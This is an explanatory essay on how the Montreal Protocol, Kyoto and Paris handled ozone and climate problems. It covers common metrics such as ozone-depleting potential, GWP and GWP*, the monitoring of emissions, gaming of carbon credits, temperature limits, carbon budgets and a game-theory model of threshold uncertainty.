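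Serious talks on limits began in December 1986. The United States wanted a 95% cut and the European Community wanted a freeze. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, they agreed to cut CFCs by 50% from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze halons from 1992. A cut of half fits Schelling's idea of a focal point, although Sunstein notes that it also had scientific support, since models projected little ozone depletion if countries carried it out.

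The treaty's members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later industrialised countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members are also cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not damage ozone but heat the climate, so the treaty weights them by a different index, global warming potential.

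### What the delegates knew

Scientists understood the basic chemistry well by 1987. They had measured the reactions in laboratories and found the expected chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. A large international assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause substantial ozone loss.

But these were forecasts, and they had changed widely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 7%. Its estimate was 16.5% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Nobody had established that ozone was declining around the world, and nobody knew what caused the Antarctic hole, which the standard models could not reproduce. Some researchers blamed CFCs and others blamed winds or the solar cycle. A research aircraft was flying into the hole from southern Chile while the delegates met in Montreal, and the mission's scientists announced their strongest evidence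 that chlorine was destroying the ozone two weeks after the signing.

NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988 that ozone had declined well beyond Antarctica. Sunstein lists this report among the assessments that led to the Montreal Protocol, but it came out six months after the protocol was signed. He says the report named CFCs as the main cause of the ozone hole. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says it recorded agreement that ozone had declined globally, but not on the causes. Both accounts can be right, because the evidence on Antarctica was much stronger than the evidence on the rest of the world.

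Governments signed the first treaty before scientists agreed on observed damage, which complicates the view that governments act once scientists agree. Grundmann notes that official histories, and Haas's work on epistemic communities, credit the treaty to scientists speaking "with one voice". Scientists did agree on the mechanism and the direction of the risk, but the later consensus on damage can explain only the tightening that followed. DuPont, for instance, announced within days of the panel's report that it would stop making CFCs.

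### A hole in the shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared public reactions to ozone loss and global warming in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). He assumed that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. People grasped the ozone threat, he argued, because it fitted images they already had. Films and video games had taught them that a shield keeps out deadly rays and that a hole in it is an emergency, and they were familiar with sunburn. Global warming had no comparable image, and the word "greenhouse" does not suggest danger.

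The ozone hole is a region of thin ozone. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick if all the ozone overhead were brought down to ground level. They draw the edge of the hole at 220 units, as Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026) explains. That is equivalent to 2.2 millimetres, compared with a usual thickness of about three. The threshold gave a gradual thinning an outline that newspapers could print on a map.

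People learned less from the image of the ozone hole than its success suggests. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change, which is false. The hole's area is also a poor guide to whether the treaty is working, because it depends on each year's weather. According to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong ring of polar winds caused the difference. If chlorine had still been at its level in 2000, the 2026 hole might have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger than the 10.5 million it reached.

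Several facts suggest that the image of the ozone hole did not move the negotiators. American consumers gave up aerosol sprays a decade before anyone had heard of a hole, although they had heard of the ozone shield. The US government began to press for international controls two years before Farman's paper. Two years after the paper, the European Community was still holding out for a freeze, and the British government, whose own scientists had found the hole, was among the most reluctant. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates worked from models of slow, global depletion and left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. Sunstein, however, thinks that the vividness of the discovery helped transform the talks, and the US Senate did vote 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and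 eventual elimination.

Ungar's argument is therefore more convincing about the public than about the treaty. Even for the public, it is hard to separate the effect of frightening imagery from how easy it was to act. Sunstein points out that people lost little by giving up aerosol sprays, and Grundmann mentions that they could buy pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. Nobody knows how many would have acted on the same imagery if it had meant giving up their cars.

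### Five firms and a cheap way out

According to a count that Grundmann cites, five firms in four countries (the United States, Germany, Britain and France) dominated world CFC production. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and low-cost substitutes were becoming available. A government could end most of the problem by dealing with a few companies, some of which stood to profit from the replacements.

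American producers had a particular reason to start supporting international limits. The 1978 ban had reduced their sales but not those of their European rivals, and they complained that the competition was unfair. An international limit would remove that disadvantage and create a world market for substitutes, in which they expected to lead. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Sunstein says that its reasons remain unclear, but lists progress on substitutes, concern for its reputation and the low profits on CFCs. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

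The treaty also gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, so a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member country and selling back to members. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. Both joined only after richer members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the transition. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), the benefits were so large relative to the costs that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build up the industry.

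Those payments continue, but the amount has fallen. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated the need for the next three years at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

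Sunstein's own explanation centres on what the United States expected to gain. He compares official estimates for the Montreal Protocol with estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement under which industrialised countries were to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The figures cover only the United States and are in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

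| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's cuts, United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with other countries taking part | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's cuts, United States acting alone | 0 | 325 |

On these numbers the United States would gain about $170 for each dollar it spent under the Montreal Protocol, and $65 even if no other country did anything. Kyoto would cost it $27 for each dollar of benefit. Sunstein concludes that the United States had no reason to cheat on ozone cuts, since it would have been wise to make them alone, and so it did not face a standard collective-action problem. He thinks some other countries would make cuts only if others did, and that many poorer countries saw little benefit in acting without payment because ozone-related skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

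The comparison reflects what officials believed at the time, and Sunstein does not vouch for the figures. Most of the Montreal benefit comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's projection that ozone loss would kill more than five million Americans by skin cancer by 2165. That projection depends on assumptions about medicine and behaviour more than a century ahead, and on giving distant deaths nearly the same weight as present ones. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, drawn from a Canadian study, that stops at 2060. It includes 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths, with total benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion. The return is about five to one, which is still excellent but far below 170 to one. He concedes that the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases would also grow dramatically if economists gave more weight to the future.

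The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. Magraw (2008) also argued that Sunstein had underrated a simpler difference, that a far broader set of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion. This second objection does not undermine Sunstein's argument about ozone, and if anything it supports the view that the Montreal Protocol was easy because so few firms had to change.

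Interests explain a good deal here, including why the United States led and Britain resisted, but they explain less well how the US government came to see its interests as it did. The estimated benefits consisted almost entirely of preventing cancers and cataracts that nobody would have connected to spray cans without Molina and Rowland's chemistry. When the Reagan administration split over whether to go beyond a freeze, a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the prevented deaths far outweighed the costs. The availability of cheap substitutes also depended partly on the prospect of regulation. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely.

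The index played a smaller part in this. Governments could have banned CFCs one at a time without it, but a percentage cut that each country could make in its own way was easier to accept than a list of separate bans, and members could tighten it later by changing a number.

### Checking the reports against the air

The treaty's members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) summary in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

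These dates are based on the assumption that countries are doing what they say. Each member reports its production, imports and exports every year, and the treaty's secretariat uses those reports to calculate the member's official consumption, as the factsheet *ODP values* (2016) explains. The reports will not include production by factories that break the law.

Scientists can check the world total from air samples. Sunlight destroys roughly one-fiftieth of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. If the air holds about 5 million tonnes, it should lose about 100,000 tonnes in a year with no new releases. If the amount falls by only 50,000 tonnes, new releases must have added the other 50,000. For years, leaks from old refrigerators and insulating foam were enough to account for the releases.

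In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed. Emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old products should have been shrinking, so new production was the most likely explanation. The Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

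Neither kind of record would have been enough alone. National reports assign each reported tonne to a country but leave out the illegal ones. Air samples include those too, but scientists can trace the gas to its source only if there is a station downwind. Large parts of the world have no such station, so nobody could locate the rest of the increase. Scientists from research networks, not treaty inspectors, caught the violation. Their networks had been measuring these gases for decades for their own purposes.

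Air measurements have since exposed a gap in the treaty that exists even when every country complies. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual figure at 3.6%. At that rate, a plant that handles 10,000 tonnes a year would release 360 tonnes instead of 50. Feedstock production has also been growing, although negotiators expected it to shrink. If this continues, the paper estimates, the ozone layer outside the polar regions will recover about seven years late. Members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 faced a similar problem with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose reported emissions do not match the amounts that monitoring stations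 find in the air.

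## Climate change: putting all greenhouse gases into one unit

Greenhouse gases let sunlight through but slow the escape of heat into space. Carbon dioxide (CO2), mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, has caused more warming than any other gas that people release. Methane, from cattle, rice fields, landfills and leaks of natural gas, comes second. Several industrial gases and nitrous oxide from fertiliser also contribute. Governments that wanted one limit for all these gases needed a way to convert between them, much as the ozone negotiators needed ozone-depleting potential, and chose global warming potential (GWP).

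### Adding up the heat

GWP compares a pulse of gas, released all at once, with a pulse of CO2 of the same mass. Scientists add up the heat that each pulse traps over a chosen period, then divide the first total by the second:

GWP(H) = [∫ a × m(t) dt] ÷ [∫ b × c(t) dt], with both sums running from t = 0 to t = H

H is the time horizon in years. On the top line, m(t) is how much of a one-kilogram pulse is still in the air t years after its release, and a is how strongly each remaining kilogram traps heat. Their product is the heating effect at time t, and the integral adds up that effect over H years. On the bottom line, b and c(t) are the CO2 values of a and m(t), so CO2 always has a GWP of 1.

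The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC 2021), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives methane a global warming potential, relative to CO2, of about 81 over 20 years and 28 over 100. The value falls because methane breaks down, with an average lifetime of about 12 years. Less than a fifth of the methane from a given release is left after 20 years, so extending the horizon to 100 years adds only about a fifth to its total warming effect. The same extension nearly quadruples CO2's total, because much of the CO2 is still in the air.

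A gas's CO2-equivalent is its mass in tonnes multiplied by its GWP. Take a country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 and 2 million tonnes of methane a year.

| Time horizon | GWP of methane | Methane in CO2-equivalent | Methane's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 81 | 162 million tonnes | 62% |
| 100 years | 28 | 56 million tonnes | 36% |
| 500 years | 8 | 16 million tonnes | 14% |

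Suppose this country can afford either to halve its methane emissions or to close coal plants that emit 40 million tonnes of CO2. Measured over 100 years, closing the plants is better, because halving methane is equivalent to cutting only 28 million tonnes of CO2. Measured over 20 years, halving methane is equivalent to cutting 81 million tonnes, about twice as much as closing the plants.

Scientists can improve estimates of how long methane lasts and how much heat it traps, but they can't measure how much a government ought to care about the 2040s compared with the 2120s. Each time horizon counts every year before the cut-off equally and ignores every year after it. A short horizon suits people who fear damage in the next few decades. *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C*, published by Carbon Brief, explains critics' objection that a short horizon implicitly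 discounts later harm. In 1990 the IPCC offered 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and attached no special significance to any of them. Governments chose 100 years. New York State's 2019 climate law used 20 years instead.

Even the 100-year value has several versions. IPCC slides give 29.8 for methane from fossil fuels and 27.0 for other methane. The fossil value is higher because methane turns into CO2 when it breaks down, and carbon from a gas field is new to the air, whereas the carbon in a cow's methane came from the air through the grass it ate. This difference is small compared with the effect of the time horizon.

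### One target for six gases

In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their combined emissions of CO2, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated industrial gas. The limits averaged about 5% below 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012. Members converted the gases into one unit using 100-year values that the IPCC had published in 1995, which counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of CO2. They kept those values through 2012, although the IPCC had raised the methane value to 23 and then 25, because governments planning cuts needed to know how much those cuts would count.

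Each limit worked as a five-year budget. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 1990 and promised an 8% cut could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years, an average of 92 million a year. It could meet the limit by closing a power station, capturing methane from its landfills or cleaning up a chemical plant, whichever cost least. The ozone treaty had limited halons and CFCs separately, but Kyoto let countries count cuts in any of its gases toward the same limit.

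Governments estimate most of these emissions in national greenhouse gas inventories because they cannot measure every source directly. Officials multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, following IPCC guidelines. If a country has a million dairy cows and each gives off 120 kilograms of methane a year, the herd emits 120,000 tonnes, or 3.36 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent at a GWP of 28. Experts from other countries then review the inventory. They can check fuel figures against sales and trade records, so national estimates for CO2 from fuel are usually accurate to within a few per cent. Estimates for farm methane and nitrous oxide, which go into the same total, can be wrong by tens of per cent or more.

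The common unit also made emissions trading possible. The European Union opened a large carbon market in 2005, in which companies that emitted less than their allowance could sell the difference. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries, which had no emissions limits of their own, earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they prevented. European companies could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions.

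*Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009), a sociological study, examines two parts of the work behind carbon markets. Scientists and negotiators had to express different gases in one unit, so that a trader who knew no chemistry could exchange one tonne of methane for 21 tonnes of CO2. Accountants had to decide what a right to emit is, and they struggled to find a standard treatment. The international accounting body issued a rule in December 2004 and withdrew it six months later, so two companies could hold identical permits and record them differently.

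*The commensurability of carbon* (Dalsgaard, 2013) describes the controversy over using carbon as a universal measure for activities that some people regard as morally distinct. In 1991, the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that methane from a poor farmer's rice field should not count in the same way as CO2 from cars in rich countries. A conversion rate based on trapped heat cannot reflect that distinction, so anyone who accepts the distinction has to account for it elsewhere, for example by giving poorer countries looser limits.

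### Credits for burning a waste gas

The most profitable credits came from HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. A factory typically produces two or three tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and can burn it cheaply. HFC-23 had a GWP of 11,700 under Kyoto's rules, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year could therefore earn 3.51 million credits, worth about €35 million at €10 each. In 2007 the researcher Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* that the HFC-23 credits expected by 2012 would be worth €4.7 billion, although capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He found that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. Nineteen factories joined, eleven of them in China, and by 2010 they had received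 about half of all the credits the mechanism had issued.

At these prices, a factory could profit by producing waste just to burn it. The rules admitted only existing factories and capped their credits according to past output, but these safeguards weren't tight enough. In 2011 Lambert Schneider reported that, according to the projects' monitoring data, some plants had produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it. In 2015 he and Anja Kollmuss found a clearer case in Russia, under a related Kyoto scheme. Plants there raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra. Any additional HCFC-22, the refrigerant, would also have depleted the ozone layer. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

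The conversion rate was sound, since HFC-23 is thousands of times as potent as CO2 (the IPCC later raised its value to 14,800), and much of the gas the factories burned would otherwise have escaped. The problem was that buyers paid a price set by expensive cuts elsewhere for cuts that cost almost nothing, and sellers could influence how much gas there was to destroy. Wara suggested paying for the incinerators directly, which is close to how the ozone treaty's fund works. The Kigali Amendment to that treaty now requires members to destroy HFC-23 as far as is practicable.

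### Kyoto's targets and the world's emissions

The Kyoto Protocol worked as an accounting system. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen concluded in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully participated in the first commitment period had complied. Nine of them had emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with permits or credits from abroad.

Some countries complied without doing anything. Russia had promised to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen by roughly a third when Soviet industry collapsed. It could increase its emissions and still meet its target, and it had a large surplus of emission allowances to offer for sale. Negotiators had measured Russia's emissions in the same unit as everyone else's, but had chosen a base year that let it meet its target without any cuts.

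Kyoto's larger problem was participation. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for industrialised countries without new commitments from developing ones. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. China had no target and became the largest emitter of CO2 within ten years. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, but Canada withdrew from the treaty in 2012 instead.

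World emissions rose from about 38 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 1990 to 59 billion in 2019, according to the IPCC. They might have risen further without Kyoto, which gave Europe a reason to build its carbon market. A common unit only let governments measure how much each of them emitted. It didn't make cuts cheaper or stop countries from leaving the effort to others, and by the estimates Sunstein used, the United States would have paid far more under Kyoto than it gained. Governments agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take part, and the countries that took part produced only about 15% of world emissions. The amendment setting these targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

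### The dispute over livestock methane

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries still report emissions in 100-year CO2-equivalents, but they now also share a temperature goal. This exposed a weakness in global warming potential (GWP), which adds up the heat trapped by a single pulse of emissions and does not directly measure temperature.

If a herd of cattle emits the same amount of methane every year, the amount of its methane in the air levels off after a few decades, because old methane breaks down about as fast as the herd adds more. The warming from it nearly levels off too. A power station that emits the same amount of CO2 every year keeps making the world warmer, because CO2 accumulates. Dwyer (2025), in *Q&A*, a guide for the website Carbon Brief, cites the IPCC's finding that the 100-year GWP overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of 3 to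 4, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

The Oxford physicist Myles Allen and colleagues developed an alternative, GWP* ("GWP star"), which depends mainly on how emissions have changed. Using a 100-year GWP of 28, their formula is approximately:

CO2-equivalent = 127 × methane emitted this year − 119 × methane emitted 20 years ago

The two methods give very different results for three imaginary countries. All the figures are in millions of tonnes.

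| Country | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | CO2-equivalent, 100-year GWP | CO2-equivalent, GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large herd, steady | 2.0 | 2.0 | 56 | 16 |
| Large herd, slowly shrinking | 2.0 | 1.8 | 50 | −9 |
| Small herd, growing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11 | 27 |

The second country emits more than four times as much methane as the third. Yet under GWP*, the second counts as removing CO2 from the air, while the third counts as emitting 27 million tonnes of it. Both results reasonably describe the effect on temperature, because the second country's contribution to warming is shrinking and the third's is growing. With this formula, methane emissions count as zero when they fall by about 3% a decade. Supporters call this "no additional warming" or "temperature neutrality".

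Climate scientists largely accept the physics behind GWP* but disagree about using it for national targets. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London told Dwyer that GWP* is a good way to translate a path of methane emissions into CO2. He objects to applying it to targets that governments negotiated with the 100-year GWP in mind, because that changes what the targets mean. He also warns that a country starting from high emissions would earn credits for very minor cuts. Applying GWP* globally and giving each country a methane budget per person would avoid this, but the countries with large herds are not asking for that.

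Allen replies that no metric can determine what a government should do. He points out that people readily call a country climate-neutral once its CO2 emissions reach zero, although the warming from its past emissions remains. He thinks a herd whose methane emissions fall by 3% a decade is in the same position in terms of temperature. This is a good answer to the claim that GWP* is bad science, but the comparison omits that the herd, unlike the country, still has emissions to cut. If those emissions stopped, most of the herd's warming would fade within decades, so maintaining that warming is a continuing choice.

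The livestock industry has embraced GWP*. One prominent advocate is Frank Mitloehner of the University of California, Davis, whose research centre gets almost all its funding from industry, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Dwyer. He denies that the metric excuses farmers, because it also makes any increase in methane look much worse. In 2021, he and colleagues calculated that methane from US cattle had added no warming since 1986. This is hard to reconcile with US government figures, which show methane from livestock digestion rising by more than 5% between 1990 and 2022.

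New Zealand, where farming produces nearly half of all emissions, was the first country to base a target on the idea. Its law had required methane from farms and waste to fall 24 to 47% below 2017 levels by 2050. In 2024 the Climate Change Commission recommended a cut of 35 to 47%. The government had also asked a separate panel what "no additional warming" would require, and the panel answered 14 to 15% if the rest of the world made moderate progress. In October 2025 the government chose 14 to 24%, and the *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025*, which set the new target, took effect on 17 December.

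The government said that a 47% cut was unrealistic and could raise the cost of producing food, according to the Science Media Centre's *NZ's new targets to manage its methane emissions*. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had also argued that less efficient countries would produce whatever milk and beef New Zealand gave up, as The Spinoff reported. This is a serious objection to cutting the herd, but it applies less to cutting the methane from each cow. In 2019, Michelle Cain, another of the metric's creators, calculated that a 24% methane cut would offset the warming from the rest of New Zealand's emissions. She warned that the country could then declare itself climate-neutral and excuse every other sector from cutting emissions. The government has kept a separate target of net zero by 2050 for the long-lived gases, which guards against this.

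On 21 May 2026, 42 climate scientists published a statement against "no additional warming" targets, according to University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026). They argued that these targets reward countries with high past emissions and penalise poorer ones that need room to develop. One signatory, Drew Shindell of Duke University, said in Inside Climate News's *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math* that a country's responsibility should depend on how its emissions now compare with those of centuries ago. The base year matters here, as it did for Russia under Kyoto. New Zealand's existing herd adds little warming relative to 2017 but a great deal relative to the time before industrialisation.

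The scientists urged governments to reject such targets, and Ireland was about to decide whether to adopt one. Agriculture produced 36% of Irish emissions in 2025, and methane made up 70% of agriculture's share, according to The Journal's *The government has completed just 10 of its 74 climate commitments*. In December 2024, Ireland's advisory council had proposed carbon budgets for 2031 to 2040 based on temperature neutrality. The scientists estimated that these would allow an extra 9 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent between 2031 and 2035, about two months of Ireland's current emissions. Das (2026), in *Why are scientists worried about the new global methane rules*, expected a decision by the summer. The climate minister had said he could not produce the 2026 climate plan until he had settled the budgets, according to The Irish Times' *Delays in updating climate policies eating into diminishing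 time for action* (2026). The plan had still not appeared in November, according to the same newspaper's *Delay of 2026 Climate Action Plan branded ‘absolute joke’* (2026).

Governments could also stop converting methane into CO2 equivalents. In July 2026, 42 farming organisations from 17 countries asked governments to report short-lived and long-lived gases separately, according to FarmingUK's *Farm groups call for overhaul of livestock emissions accounting*. Scientists had proposed much the same for climate targets in a *Consensus Article Calling for Separate Indication of Short and Long-Lived Greenhouse Gases*. Separate figures would give more information than a single total and let anyone apply whichever metric they prefer. But New Zealand has had a separate target for cutting methane by a set percentage since 2019, and its government and scientists still disagreed about how large the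 percentage should be.

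## Climate change: choosing a temperature limit

Governments can add up their emissions in a common unit, but they still have to decide how much warming to allow. In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, they promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not agree on how much warming would be dangerous. They did not adopt a numerical limit until 2010, when they settled on 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. In 2015 they added a stricter one of 1.5°C.

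### Where 2°C came from

The economist William Nordhaus suggested a 2°C limit in a working paper in 1975. He reasoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years, but he called this way of setting a standard deeply unsatisfactory. In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed two limits, 1°C and 2°C. They expected that the climate might respond in rapid and unpredictable ways beyond the first, and that the risk of grave damage would rise quickly beyond the second.

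In 1995 Germany's scientific advisory council on global change calculated a limit for warming. It took the highest average temperature of the recent geological past, about 16.1°C, and added half a degree on the assumption that people and nature could tolerate slightly more. The global average at the time was about 15.3°C, which left room for another 1.3°C. Including the warming that had already happened, the limit was about 2°C. The half degree was a judgement, and adding a full degree instead would have given a limit of about 2.5°C.

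The European Union's environment ministers adopted the 2°C limit in June 1996 and promoted it for the next thirteen years. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, a small group of leaders wrote an accord that recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The full conference only took note of the accord, but a year later in Cancún governments formally adopted the limit over Bolivia's objection. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that there was no scientific view that danger begins at 2°C. Scientists agreed that dangerous thresholds exist, but not on where they are.

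### How small islands won 1.5°C

A 2°C limit was too high for low-lying countries such as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands, because the eventual rise in sea level could make them uninhabitable. The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of about forty members, called for a 1.5°C limit before Copenhagen, and campaigners took up the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". They did not get this limit, but in Cancún they won a promise that governments would review whether 2°C was strict enough.

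The review ran from 2013 to 2015, and officials questioned more than seventy experts. The final report rejected the idea of 2°C as a guardrail below which warming is safe. It described 2°C instead as a defence line, and said that less warming would be better. Saudi Arabia resisted giving this conclusion any formal weight. At the Paris conference in December 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a "high ambition coalition" that grew to about a hundred countries, including the United States and the members of the European Union. The coalition made it harder for the large developing countries and oil producers to present the dispute as one between rich and poor.

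In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The small islands had no economic power to trade for the 1.5°C goal, so its inclusion is some evidence against the view that only powerful countries' interests count. But the large emitters also gave up little. Each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. It must report on its progress, but the agreement has no formula for dividing emissions cuts among countries and no penalty for missing a target. Rich countries also secured a statement that the article on climate damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

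The lower limit did have consequences. In Paris, governments invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming, and in 2018 it projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. It also found that to stay near 1.5°C, people would have to remove as much CO2 as they release, known as net zero, by around 2050. Many governments then adopted 2050 as their target year. Fewer would probably have done so if the only agreed limit had been 2°C, which allows about twenty years longer to reach net zero.

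### From a temperature to a carbon budget

No government controls the world's temperature, so scientists have to translate the limit into emissions. This is easier for CO2 than for other gases because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have released. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, and these two effects roughly cancel out. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

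A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still release before warming reaches a chosen limit. In simplified form:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − further warming from other pollutants) ÷ warming per tonne of CO2

Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that human activity had caused 1.36°C of warming by 2024, leaving 0.14°C before the 1.5°C limit. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that allows about 310 billion tonnes of further emissions. If methane and other pollutants add another 0.06°C, only 0.08°C remains for CO2, and the budget falls to about 180 billion tonnes. Forster's team used a fuller method and estimated a remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025 for an even chance of staying below the limit.

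In November 2025, the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated a somewhat larger budget of 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. If emissions in 2026 were similar, about 128 billion tonnes would be left at the start of 2027, or three years' worth. For 2°C, the group put the budget at 1,055 billion tonnes, or 25 years' worth. The estimates for 1.5°C differ so much because the limit is close. An error of 0.05°C in measuring past warming changes the budget by about 110 billion tonnes, which is most of what is left.

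A budget also makes the question of fairness harder to avoid. An equal split of 128 billion tonnes among 8.2 billion people is about 16 tonnes each. The average American emits that much from fossil fuels in little more than a year, and the average Indian in about seven years. The Paris Agreement has no provision for dividing the budget, and governments have never agreed on how to do it.

### How a known danger line could change the game

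Cutting emissions is usually a collective-action problem, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. A disaster that begins at a known threshold could change this. Suppose ten countries have 20 units of money each, and a disaster will cost each of them 20 units unless together they spend at least 100 to prevent it.

If each country gives 10, they reach 100 and each keeps 10. A country that cuts its contribution by even one unit brings on the disaster, so it saves at most 10 and loses 20. No country gains by cutting back, so the arrangement is stable without penalties or inspectors. It is also stable for every country to give nothing, because a single country that gave all its 20 units would still fall far short of 100 and waste its money. The countries therefore face a coordination game, like the landowners who need a sea wall.

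Now suppose nobody knows the exact amount needed. It could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. The average is still 100, but once the countries have given 50, each extra unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A disaster would cost each country 20 units, so giving one more unit saves that country only 0.2 units on average. Each country therefore does better by keeping the unit, even though giving it would save the ten countries 2 units in all. Their best plan as a group would be to give 15 each and be certain of safety. But each can save money by giving less, so contributions fall until they all give nothing.

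The width of the range decides which of these situations the countries are in. If the range is R units wide, an extra unit reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R and saves its giver 20/R. It costs 1, so it is worth giving only if:

20/R ≥ 1, which means R ≤ 20

If the threshold lies between 95 and 105, the width of the range, R, is 10, and each extra unit saves the country that contributes it 2. The countries can then sustain cooperation at 10.5 each. If the threshold lies between 85 and 115, R is 30, an extra unit saves only 0.67, and free-riding returns. When R is exactly 20, a country is indifferent between contributing the extra unit and withholding it. A small improvement in the science could therefore make cooperation possible if it narrowed the range from 21 to 19, but even halving the range from 100 to 50 would have no effect.

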